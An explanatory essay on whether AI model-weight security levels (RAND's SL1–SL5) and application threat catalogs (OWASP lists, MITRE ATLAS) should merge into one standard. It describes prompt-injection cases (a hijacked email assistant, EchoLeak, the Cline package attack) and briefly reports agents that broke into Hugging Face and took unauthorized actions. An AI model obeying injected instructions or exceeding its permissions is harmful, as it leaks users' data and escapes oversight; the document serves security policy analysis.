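# One unified standard or several: how to set security standards for AI model weights and AI applications

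## What weight security levels and application threat catalogs each protect

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence can draw on two groups of security documents. The first covers model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its capabilities. The best-known document in this group defines five security levels, based on how capable a thief the developer's defences could stop. The second group covers the applications that companies build on top of models, and consists mainly of lists of attacks. The two groups were developed separately for different readers, and it is an open question whether they should become one standard.

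Suppose a developer meets one of the higher levels for weight security, and a customer builds an email assistant on the developer's model. An outsider sends the customer a message with instructions buried in its text. The assistant reads the message, follows the instructions and forwards private correspondence to the outsider. Probably no one has breached a standard, because of what each document covers.

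Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's limits or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. RAND also said that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered.

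The customer lost email through an agent. An agent is a system in which a model uses tools and takes actions towards a goal, such as an assistant that can search a mailbox and send replies. The customer is a deployer, an organization that puts a model or agent to use, often without holding the model's weights. The customer here sends text to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back.

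The outsider used prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection the attacker types the text into the application, for instance by telling a shop's support chatbot to ignore its rules and look up other people's orders. In indirect injection the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or, in this case, an email.

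The outsider harmed the customer without stealing a password, by using the assistant's permission to read the mailbox and send mail. This is authorized-access abuse, which is harm that someone does through valid access. A contractor who uses a company login to copy confidential files for a competitor is a more traditional example.

### RAND's five levels

RAND confined its work to the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, those that match or exceed the best of their day. It first ranked attackers in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or routes a thief might use to get closer to the weights, and asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Last, it sorted defensive measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

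RAND placed each measure against a route at the lowest security level whose attackers can feasibly use that route, which it took to mean a score above 1. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3, so specific defences against them become necessary only at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, since some precautions, such as several layers of defence, are not specific to any one route.

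*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions of attackers and levels. The table condenses these definitions, and its last column gives a few examples from much longer lists.

| Attacker | Comparable operation | Matching level | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
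| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; external security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; an insider threat program; two independent security layers |
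| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure that a state built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

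The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 must also have every measure from SL1 to SL3 in place. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A well-defended network, for example, is of little use if a less secure copy of the weights is stored elsewhere.

RAND sorts its 38 routes into nine categories, eight of which would be familiar to security staff at an embassy or a bank. Thieves may run unauthorized code, compromise credentials, and undermine or bypass the access control system. They may also tap data and networks that are hard to reach, enter the building, attack through suppliers, or bribe and extort staff. Only five routes are specific to AI: existing flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate compromise of its supply chain, prompts that trigger the execution of code, model extraction, and model distillation. Attackers can carry out extraction and distillation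 without a break-in, by querying the model and using its answers to reconstruct or imitate it. Protecting weights is therefore mostly a matter of ordinary security, but at a stricter level than all but a few companies have had reason to attempt.

RAND's security levels include some measures that an application developer would recognize, such as detecting hostile inputs at SL3. RAND presumably included them because an attacker can use a hostile prompt to reach the weights; it left out prompt injection that does not lead to code execution.

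The security levels that matter most for the most dangerous models have the weakest expert consensus behind them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security personnel and security staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A separate project, the SL5 Standard, has since taken up that level.

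RAND meant its benchmarks to inform security teams' decisions and called them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." RAND does not grade developers against them, so a developer that claims SL3 is comparing itself with a published benchmark, which is much weaker evidence of security than a certificate.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since applied the same method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They kept the five attacker categories but wrote a second set of levels, because people carry insights in their heads and share them in conversation as well as storing them on servers. They list 44 attack routes, six of them new. They suggest that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. The attacker categories therefore carried over intact, but the measures carried over only in part, even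 though both assets belonged to the same company. Customers' agents differ from weights much more than insights do.

### The OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS

The best-known documents on AI application security come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its GenAI Security Project first published a similar list for applications of large language models (LLMs) in 2023. The current edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, was published on August 3, 2026. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed to it and that it is meant for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Each entry explains a risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The guide also maps its risks to other frameworks, including CWE, a catalog of software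 weaknesses.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled queries that run up costs, disrupt the service or let someone clone the model)
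7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the document stores from which an application looks up text for the model)
10. Improper output handling (passing the model's text unchecked to other software)

According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition of the OWASP list dropped its separate entry for model theft and now includes model cloning under unbounded consumption.

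The ranking combines practitioners' opinions with data from thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, which ranks first, would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend against injection so heavily that few clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the same could be said of almost any risk that experts fear and incident records do not show, so the first-place ranking rests more on judgment than on incident data. There is firmer support for the ranking of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement of the list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called it the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly.

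Excessive agency is also the entry most relevant to what the email customer could have done. OWASP's advice on injection is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. An assistant that could draft messages but not send them would have prevented this particular leak even if the injection had succeeded.

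A second OWASP list, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, covers AI agents. Its title includes the year 2026, but OWASP (2025) released it on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners. The August 2026 LLM list maps to this edition. The agentic list has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

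Most entries come with a real example. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that closely resembles the case of the email customer. One crafted email could extract corporate data without the user clicking anything, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a vendor's guide to the list.

Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports OWASP's position that the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause downstream effects. Many incidents fall under both lists, and OWASP advises people to read both. The leaked email, for example, counts as prompt injection on one list and goal hijack on the other. Application security therefore already has an overlap problem before anyone tries to combine it with weight security.

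MITRE ATLAS is organized differently, as a matrix. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how hackers behave. The columns are tactics, meaning what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). Each column lists the techniques that serve that tactic. Each technique has an identifier, a description, and links to any mitigations and case studies. MITRE publishes updates as numbered versions and does not rank the entries. Security analysts use the catalog to describe attacks in a common vocabulary, and red teams, who attack a system to test it, use it to plan exercises.

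RAND knew ATLAS well and consulted it, but decided not to organize its own 38 routes that way. It explained that its purpose was too different, since it wanted to focus on theft of weights and to spare readers from outside the security industry additional terminology. That was an editorial choice about one report, so it is weak evidence that the two cannot fit together.

### Four kinds of document

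These documents are hard to compare partly because they are different kinds of documents. A company that tries to act on a security level or a threat list will also encounter two other kinds, control sets and management system standards. A control is a single safeguard that a standard requires or recommends, and a control set is a collection of them. A management system standard sets rules for how an organization identifies and handles risks, but leaves much of the technical result to the organization.

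| Kind of document | What it contains | Example | Bearing on the leaked email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Rungs, each tied to the strongest attacker a system should withstand | RAND's SL1 to SL5 | None, since the weights stayed put |
| Threat catalog | A maintained list of attack types or techniques | The OWASP lists; MITRE ATLAS | Describes the attack and suitable mitigations, without a pass mark |
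| Control set | Safeguards that an organization must or should have | NIST SP 800-171 | Depends on whether the customer lacked a safeguard in the set |
| Management system standard | Rules for identifying and handling risks | ISO/IEC 27001 | Depends on whether the customer had assessed the risk and acted on its assessment |

In practice, these kinds of standards are mixed. RAND's SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a control set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for contractors that hold sensitive government information. SL4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government baseline for cloud services. On the application side, OWASP has taken over the Agent Control Standard, a donated project meant to move OWASP's guidance on agents towards enforcement while agents are running.

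RAND chose fixed security levels, although general frameworks have moved away from them and let each organization set its own requirements. That flexibility suits companies that answer only for their own losses, but it means two companies can follow the same framework and have very different ideas of what counts as secure. RAND thought this was a serious problem where the public bears the risk. Fixed levels avoid it, but RAND acknowledged that they draw attention towards a predefined list and away from an organization's particular needs.

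The developer in the example rightly keeps its grade, because the grade covers only theft of the weights. The customer fell to an attack that appears on both OWASP lists, but those lists describe risks and contain no requirements the customer could have violated. If the customer had adopted a control set or a management system standard, it may have failed to meet it, but only the customer's own records could confirm that. A buyer who took the developer's grade as assurance about the assistant would have made an understandable mistake.

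There are broadly three ways to set these standards, though few authors have argued directly for any of them. The first is to merge weight security levels and application threat catalogs into one graded standard, so that a high grade would cover the customer's assistant as well as the developer's weights. The second is to keep them separate, on the grounds that a developer guarding weights and a customer running an agent face different attackers and control different systems. The third is to put the safeguards that weights and applications both need into a shared base, then add separate parts for each.

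## The case for one graded standard

Merging the two groups would mean extending RAND's levels to cover prompt injection, agents' connections to other software, and abuse of authorized access. An email assistant would then be rated SL3 if it could likely withstand a crime syndicate or a malicious insider, whether the attacker wanted the model's weights or a customer's mailbox. Hardly anyone has proposed exactly this, but many people want some kind of unified standard for AI security. Most of the case for merging comes from their complaints and RAND's own reasoning.

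### Attacks that cross from application to infrastructure

The simplest argument for merging the standards is that one attack can involve both of the areas they cover. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post, describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. The attacker wrote instructions into the title of an issue, a report that users file about the software. Anthropic's model Claude followed them and installed a malicious package. The package corrupted stored files that the project's automated build system reuses, which let the attacker steal the credentials used to publish Cline's extension for the VS Code editor.

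The attack began as prompt injection and ended as credential theft. If the stolen credentials had given access to model weights, the same steps would have led to weight theft. A standard that covers only the application, or only the systems beneath it, would address only part of such an attack.

RAND already accepts part of this argument. The routes it lists for attackers to reach the weights include access that the organization itself approved and prompts that trigger code execution, so a developer that runs an agent near its weights should already be defending against something like the Cline attack. The full case for one standard also depends on the premise that a leaked mailbox matters enough in itself to belong in the same standard as stolen weights. That is plausible for an agent that can read a hospital's records, but much less so for a shop's chatbot.

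Official guidance written for one side can also leave gaps on the other. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for handling incidents while developers train and test highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the document's definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. The monitoring the document recommends also omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

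### A grade that rules can cite

A contract can require SL3 in a single line, and the supplier can look up what that means. The OWASP Top 10 is hard to require this way because it has no pass mark. Several AI companies also publish safety policies in which they promise stronger security for more dangerous models, often by naming the attackers they should be able to stop. In 2024, RAND found that these policies lacked concrete plans for security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint. With a merged grade, the same policies and contracts could also cover a company's agents.

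The US Congress has come closest to asking for a single graded standard. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop one security framework for the AI that the department acquires. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chains, and it explicitly covers model weights. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. They apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, including many firms with no weights of their own. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the department buys enough for its rules to become de facto standards elsewhere.

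Section 1513 still falls short of a single graded standard. It does not mention prompt injection, and it calls for requirements tailored to each contractor's task. Where feasible, it calls for a general design for all the department's software, with special components for highly capable AI, which is closer to a shared base than to a single scale. Crowell & Moring also notes that the section sets no deadline for implementation.

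Without a graded standard, officials may have to judge for themselves how secure each supplier is. A bill now in the Senate, S. 5601, is an example. It would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of weights, and recertify this at least every 90 days. The bill, as reported, names no security level for them to meet, so the Pentagon would have to work out from the descriptions which suppliers were secure.

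A rule can, however, cite a document that has no grades. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, first proposed its own framework of subcontractor duties for purchases of language models. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the GSA then switched to requirements tied to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide without levels. Rule-makers evidently value having a document to cite, but any stable document can meet that need. The need favours a merged grade mainly where one rule has to cover both the weights and the companies that build on them, as S. 5601 would.

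### Easy certificates and duplicated work

If there were separate certificates, a firm could earn the easier one and advertise it. SC Media's *Risk advisory* describes how this might happen within a single application. A company's model passes a test of whether it refuses hostile requests, but the system that looks up documents for the model still fetches files the user has no right to see. The company could truthfully advertise the test result, and most buyers would take it to mean the product was secure.

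A developer could use a high grade for the security of its weights to sell an assistant whose permissions were set carelessly. Under a merged standard, the developer would not get that grade until both the weights and the assistant were secure enough, provided that the weaker of the two set the grade. This is a prediction, since OWASP issues no certificates with its lists and RAND does not grade anyone. The argument becomes stronger if regulators or buyers begin to reward certificates.

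Security frameworks for AI already overlap. A company that wants to secure its email assistant can start with OWASP's two lists, then turn to CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, which announces separate guides for language models, agents and the protocol that connects models to tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* has five levels and twelve categories, and refers readers to a different document for the full set of controls. A company that follows several of these will probably describe the same access restrictions several times.

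No one seems to have measured how much work this wastes, or whether it leads buyers to choose worse products. A unified standard could also become just one more framework among many, which is roughly what has happened so far.

### What the proposals would unify

Most people who complain about fragmentation want to unify something other than a grade. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a unified taxonomy of attacks. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 more detailed subtechniques. The objectives include goal hijacking and model theft, so a red team can use the same list to plan tests for prompt injection and for the reconstruction of weights. The framework also covers 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and bad medical advice, which have little to do with protecting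 weights.

Chang and colleagues award no levels, and they acknowledge that their first release does not fully match attacks to controls. They hope that control catalogs and standard tests will follow so that buyers can compare the security of different systems, which would bring the framework much closer to a graded standard. In their comparison of frameworks, only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven dimensions, but they were scoring their own work. The comparison does not include RAND's levels.

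In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman, chief executive of Lasso Security, calls for a universal standard with concrete, auditable controls and an independent process for certifying companies. He argues that without one, companies struggle after a breach to show that they had followed best practice, and teams within the same company adopt conflicting strategies. In *The Key Components of a Comprehensive AI Security Standard* (2026), Schulman divides such a standard into model lifecycle management, access management and operational security.

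That outline has no graded levels and no item on the theft of weights, so a developer could not use it in place of RAND's work. Schulman also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company, Lasso Security, offers its own framework, *The AI Security Framework for LLMs & Agents*, on the grounds that no unified standard exists.

OWASP has gone further than either. Version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard contains 191 testable requirements, in twelve chapters that range from training data and infrastructure to agents. One requirement is that agents' credentials change on a defined schedule. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels, and an organization picks its target level based on how risky its system is. This is a single graded standard for much of what a merger would cover, although none of the chapter titles mentions weights. Unlike RAND's levels,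 OWASP's are not tied to defined classes of attacker, so a buyer cannot tell from level 3 whether a system would stop a crime syndicate or an intelligence agency.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also combines security for model weights and AI applications, though only as guidance. It puts access control, secure storage, input validation and runtime monitoring in one table. Using threats from OWASP and another catalog, it orders the detailed controls by how much they might reduce risk rather than sorting them into levels.

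AI developers are building their own shared scale, but only for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four components, including how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities and how easy it is to use. The scores describe attacks rather than how secure a company is.

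*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal on enforcement. US federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, much as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. The hazards are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the framework would barely apply to a hijacked email assistant at an ordinary company.

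### Whether RAND's argument carries over to applications

The best reason to have fixed levels at all is still RAND's concern that flexible frameworks leave companies with "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. When the public bears the losses, one security team's unusual opinion can hurt people who had no say in it, and outsiders need to know what a company's security claims mean.

The same is true of some applications. The leaked email mostly hurt the customer and its correspondents, but more capable agents can do damage well outside the company that runs them. In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive says about half of the recent incidents in which frontier developers' agents took unauthorized actions reached an outside party. Those agents were in training or testing, so the incidents are better evidence about powerful agents than about the average company's assistant.

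RAND's argument also depends on the systems being similar. RAND says that narrower standards that favour concrete requirements over flexibility, such as ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems and FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic modules, cover systems that have more in common. Frontier models are alike in that their weights take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, and developers usually serve them through an API. Deployers' agents vary much more. One may only search public web pages while another pays invoices, so a single list of safeguards would be excessive for the first or inadequate for the second.

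A merged standard could deal with this by basing the required level on what an agent can access and do, as OWASP's verification standard bases its levels on a system's risk. Some of the flexibility would return, because someone has to judge the risk. But developers using RAND's levels must similarly judge how dangerous a model is before they know which level it needs.

RAND's attacker categories are harder to carry over to applications because they rank attackers largely by money, staff and time, while the Cline attacker got in with a line of text. A deployer that could stop every attack an amateur could mount might already have solved most of its prompt injection problem, which would make SL1 very hard to reach. A merged standard would therefore need to set application requirements mainly by the harm an agent could do, and use RAND's attacker categories for the rest.

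### What a merged SL3 might require

The developer's half of a merged SL3 already exists in detail. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalog of controls. RAND designed them so that an organization could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. No equivalent exists for a deployer that rents access to a model. The middle column below follows RAND's original SL3, and the right-hand column is a reconstruction based on OWASP's advice to limit what a model may do and on the recommendations in the TechRadar and SC Media articles.

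| Area | Developer with weights | Deployer without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff use the weights only through restricted software; several people approve sensitive access | The agent has narrow, short-lived credentials; a person approves payments and messages to new recipients |
| Hostile input | Detection of hostile prompts; limits on queries per credential | Tests that hostile text cannot make the system fetch files outside the user's permissions |
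| Insiders | An insider threat program; automated detection of unusual activity | Checks on staff and contractors who can change the agent's instructions or permissions |
| Layers of defence | Two independent layers | An input filter, and permission limits that hold even if the model is fooled |
| Suppliers | Suppliers about as secure as the developer | A model from a developer at SL3 |
| Testing | An elite outside team with access to design and code | An outside team that tries to hijack the agent; logs that the agent cannot alter |

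The customer in the email example would fail this version of SL3 because its assistant could write to a stranger without anyone's approval. The developer could keep SL3 for its own systems, but the customer would have to earn a separate grade for the assistant.

One objection is that most deployers could never be graded, because there are far too many of them, few can afford an elite outside team, and none controls the model. The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) offers a partial answer, because it grades contractors by the sensitivity of the information they handle. Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) explains that level 1 has 17 requirements, and contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2 has 110 and calls for either a yearly self-assessment or an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more for a select group,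 which the government assesses. A merged AI standard could likewise let a shop assess its own chatbot and require outside assessment only for agents that could do serious harm.

A graded standard could still apply to deployers that don't control the model they use. The GSA's new clause already holds contractors responsible when they build on someone else's model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says contractors can use a subcontractor's existing audit and certification materials to show they chose the subcontractor carefully, although they may still depend on the model's provider to tell them about changes and security incidents. A deployer could similarly use the developer's grade to support its own.

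CMMC's move to outside assessment is on hold, however. On July 13, 2026, the defence department, now calling itself the Department of War (2026), suspended the program's second phase four months before it was due to begin and started a review of the whole program. The first phase's self-assessment requirements remain. The review aims partly to lower barriers for small and medium-sized contractors, and companies of that size would also struggle most to earn a merged grade.

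## The case for keeping the standards separate

A small company that rents a model has no weights to steal, so most of a standard for securing weights would be irrelevant to it. The case for separate standards starts with mismatches like this one, and much of it comes from authors' reasons for keeping their own documents narrow.

### How protecting weights differs from protecting agents

Hardly anyone needs to read a frontier model's weights. Researchers and customers mostly need the model's answers, which a server can supply without letting them copy the weights. The developer can therefore tightly restrict access to the weights and treat almost any attempt to read them as suspicious. An email assistant, by contrast, has to read text from strangers to be useful, so its owner has to worry much more about what it does than about who can reach it.

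An agent's boundary is also hard to define. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, treat an agent as a set of connected parts that includes at least one language model. They acknowledge that this leaves the line between the agent and its environment unclear, and suggest drawing nested boundaries. Someone assessing weight security can start from the weights and work outwards, but someone assessing an agent first has to decide which mailboxes, websites and other agents to count as part of it.

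Nevo, first author on RAND's report on weights, later helped write a separate research agenda on agents. It has three aims: protecting agents from attack, protecting what users entrust to them, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. As a research agenda, it didn't need to fit RAND's security levels, but the problems it describes have little to do with theft.

The attackers differ too. States are a serious threat to weights, whereas anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can try to hijack an assistant. The contrast isn't perfect, since amateurs also find exposed passwords at AI companies. But money and staff help someone stealing weights far more than they help someone trying to fool a shop's chatbot, so RAND's attacker classes fit applications poorly.

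The developer controls the weights, while the deployer usually controls what the agent is allowed to do. A merged standard would have to include requirements for how a developer isolates its servers and how a shop limits its chatbot's access to orders, and neither could carry out the other's requirements. It would need one list for organizations with weights and another for those without, which arguably makes it two standards.

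Finally, the defences for model weights are more mature than those for applications. Companies have protected valuable files from thieves for decades, and RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Prompt injection is a newer problem. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a submission to the US government, calls it "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models". The Forum said that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and the environment it runs in, but were not designed for the model or for the harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and use of tools. It also asked the government to develop repeatable ways to measure how well agents resist injection.

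Without such measurements, any pass mark for injection in a merged standard would be a guess, and the agent requirements would probably need revision more often than the weight requirements. This argument is weaker at SL4 and SL5, where experts also disagree about weights.

Researchers already tend to treat weight security and application security as separate problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide research agenda, includes tamper-resistant hardware for weights among its ten most important areas and lists agent permissions and agent risk management as separate items. However, researchers have no particular reason to combine these topics in a list, so this shows little about how to write a standard.

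### RAND's reasons for covering only weights

RAND limited its scope to weights because value is concentrated in them and protecting them is feasible. It was comparing weights with other assets a developer might protect, such as training data and model architecture, not with customers' agents. Its reasons therefore support separate standards only indirectly, and both have weakened somewhat since 2024.

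Weights are valuable because they combine everything expensive about a model: computing power, data and improvements in training. Reproducing them requires all three, but a thief who has them needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers, has weakened this reason for separate standards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is true, they extracted some of Claude's capabilities without obtaining its weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs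 of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Securing the servers that hold the weights would not prevent such purchases.

Distillation may expose the public to much the same danger as a theft of the weights. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, warned in testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. RAND's list of attack routes includes distillation, but much of the defence consists of spotting suspicious accounts, which is more like running an application than guarding a server.

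A stolen model also loses value as other models catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, still trails the best closed models by the company's own account but beats some of them at certain tasks.

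A thief who gets the weights has the whole model immediately, while a distiller has to train an imitation that may be worse. Weights are therefore valuable enough to deserve their own standard, but a developer can't assume that a high grade on that standard protects the model's capabilities from every competitor.

RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer does not have exclusive control over them. Weights are too large to memorize, and most people who use them can do so through software that makes copying difficult.

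Developers have not necessarily protected model weights well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, others have made no public commitments, and data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks by 2024, so the two accounts are consistent only if a leak does not count as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a skilled thief would try to avoid detection.

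Developers' own agents may also make weights harder to isolate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

RAND's second reason still holds as a comparison. RAND thinks an organization could implement its SL3 controls within a year, and nobody can offer a similar timetable for solving prompt injection. If one standard covered both weights and applications, slow progress on prompt injection could delay requirements for weights that developers could meet now.

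### A second ladder for algorithmic insights

RAND researchers faced a smaller version of the merger question when they decided how to cover algorithmic insights. In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote five separate insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, instead of adding measures for insights to each existing level. They called the original levels weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish the two sets.

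They did this mainly because insights can't be confined to servers as weights can. Keeping weights on servers rules out many kinds of theft from WSL2 upwards. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #192* that red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace chat system, by exploiting flaws at third parties. A careful developer would never put weights in a chat system, but its researchers probably discuss their ideas there every day.

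The insight levels therefore rely on compartments, which limit how much any one person can learn. At ISL2, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A developer that only wanted to protect its weights would probably benefit little from many of these measures, and its research would suffer.

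The two ladders still have a lot in common:

| | Weight levels | Insight levels |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | OC1 to OC5 | The same five classes |
| Attack categories | Nine | The same nine, with some different routes |
| Measures | A full list for each level | The matching weight level's measures, plus new or adapted ones |
| Where the asset is | On servers | In code, documents, conversations and people's heads |
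| Settings analysed | Five, from training to customers' own premises | None in particular; the measures address attack routes in any setting |
| Main approach | Keep the weights in few places and restrict access | Divide knowledge into compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer has to reach a suitable security level for its weights before it can protect its insights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The insight levels are therefore good evidence for grading weights and insights separately, but not for setting those grades in unrelated documents.

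Separate grades are useful when a developer has good reason to protect one asset more than another. A developer at WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights can report both. With a single grade, it would have to report level 2, which understates the protection on its weights, or pay for level 4 measures on insights that it doesn't think need them.

Extending this reasoning to customers' agents is a fairly strong inference, because a customer's agent has a different owner from the weights and mostly different attackers, while insights have the same owner and attackers as the weights. RAND also published its more general advice separately, in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which helps a wider group of readers assess risks to AI systems.

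### Guidance for whoever controls each layer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) separates agent security from other AI security issues according to who can address them. Its definition covers attacks on agents that people have deployed for harmless purposes and accidents in which agents harm their own users, but not criminals' use of agents to attack others. Although the Forum wasn't trying to distinguish agents from weights, this definition largely excludes weight theft.

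The Forum assigns responsibility to five groups:

- Developers work on making models resist injection, and anticipate how customers will use them.
- Deployers isolate agents, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour.
- Other companies supply the tools and harnesses that developers and deployers build into their agents.
- Third parties, such as online shops that agents visit, may be able to check what an agent has authority to do.
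- Users choose the tasks and decide how much access to grant.

Security guidance, the Forum argues, should fit "the specific actor and the layers over which they have direct control".

The leaked email shows why this makes sense. The Forum describes a nearly identical attack and says it works only because the agent can read messages from strangers, see private data and send messages out. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A deployer can stop the attack by removing any one of the three, for instance by letting the assistant write only to approved recipients. This makes the assistant less useful, but the deployer can do it without the developer's help and without knowing how the developer stores the model's weights.

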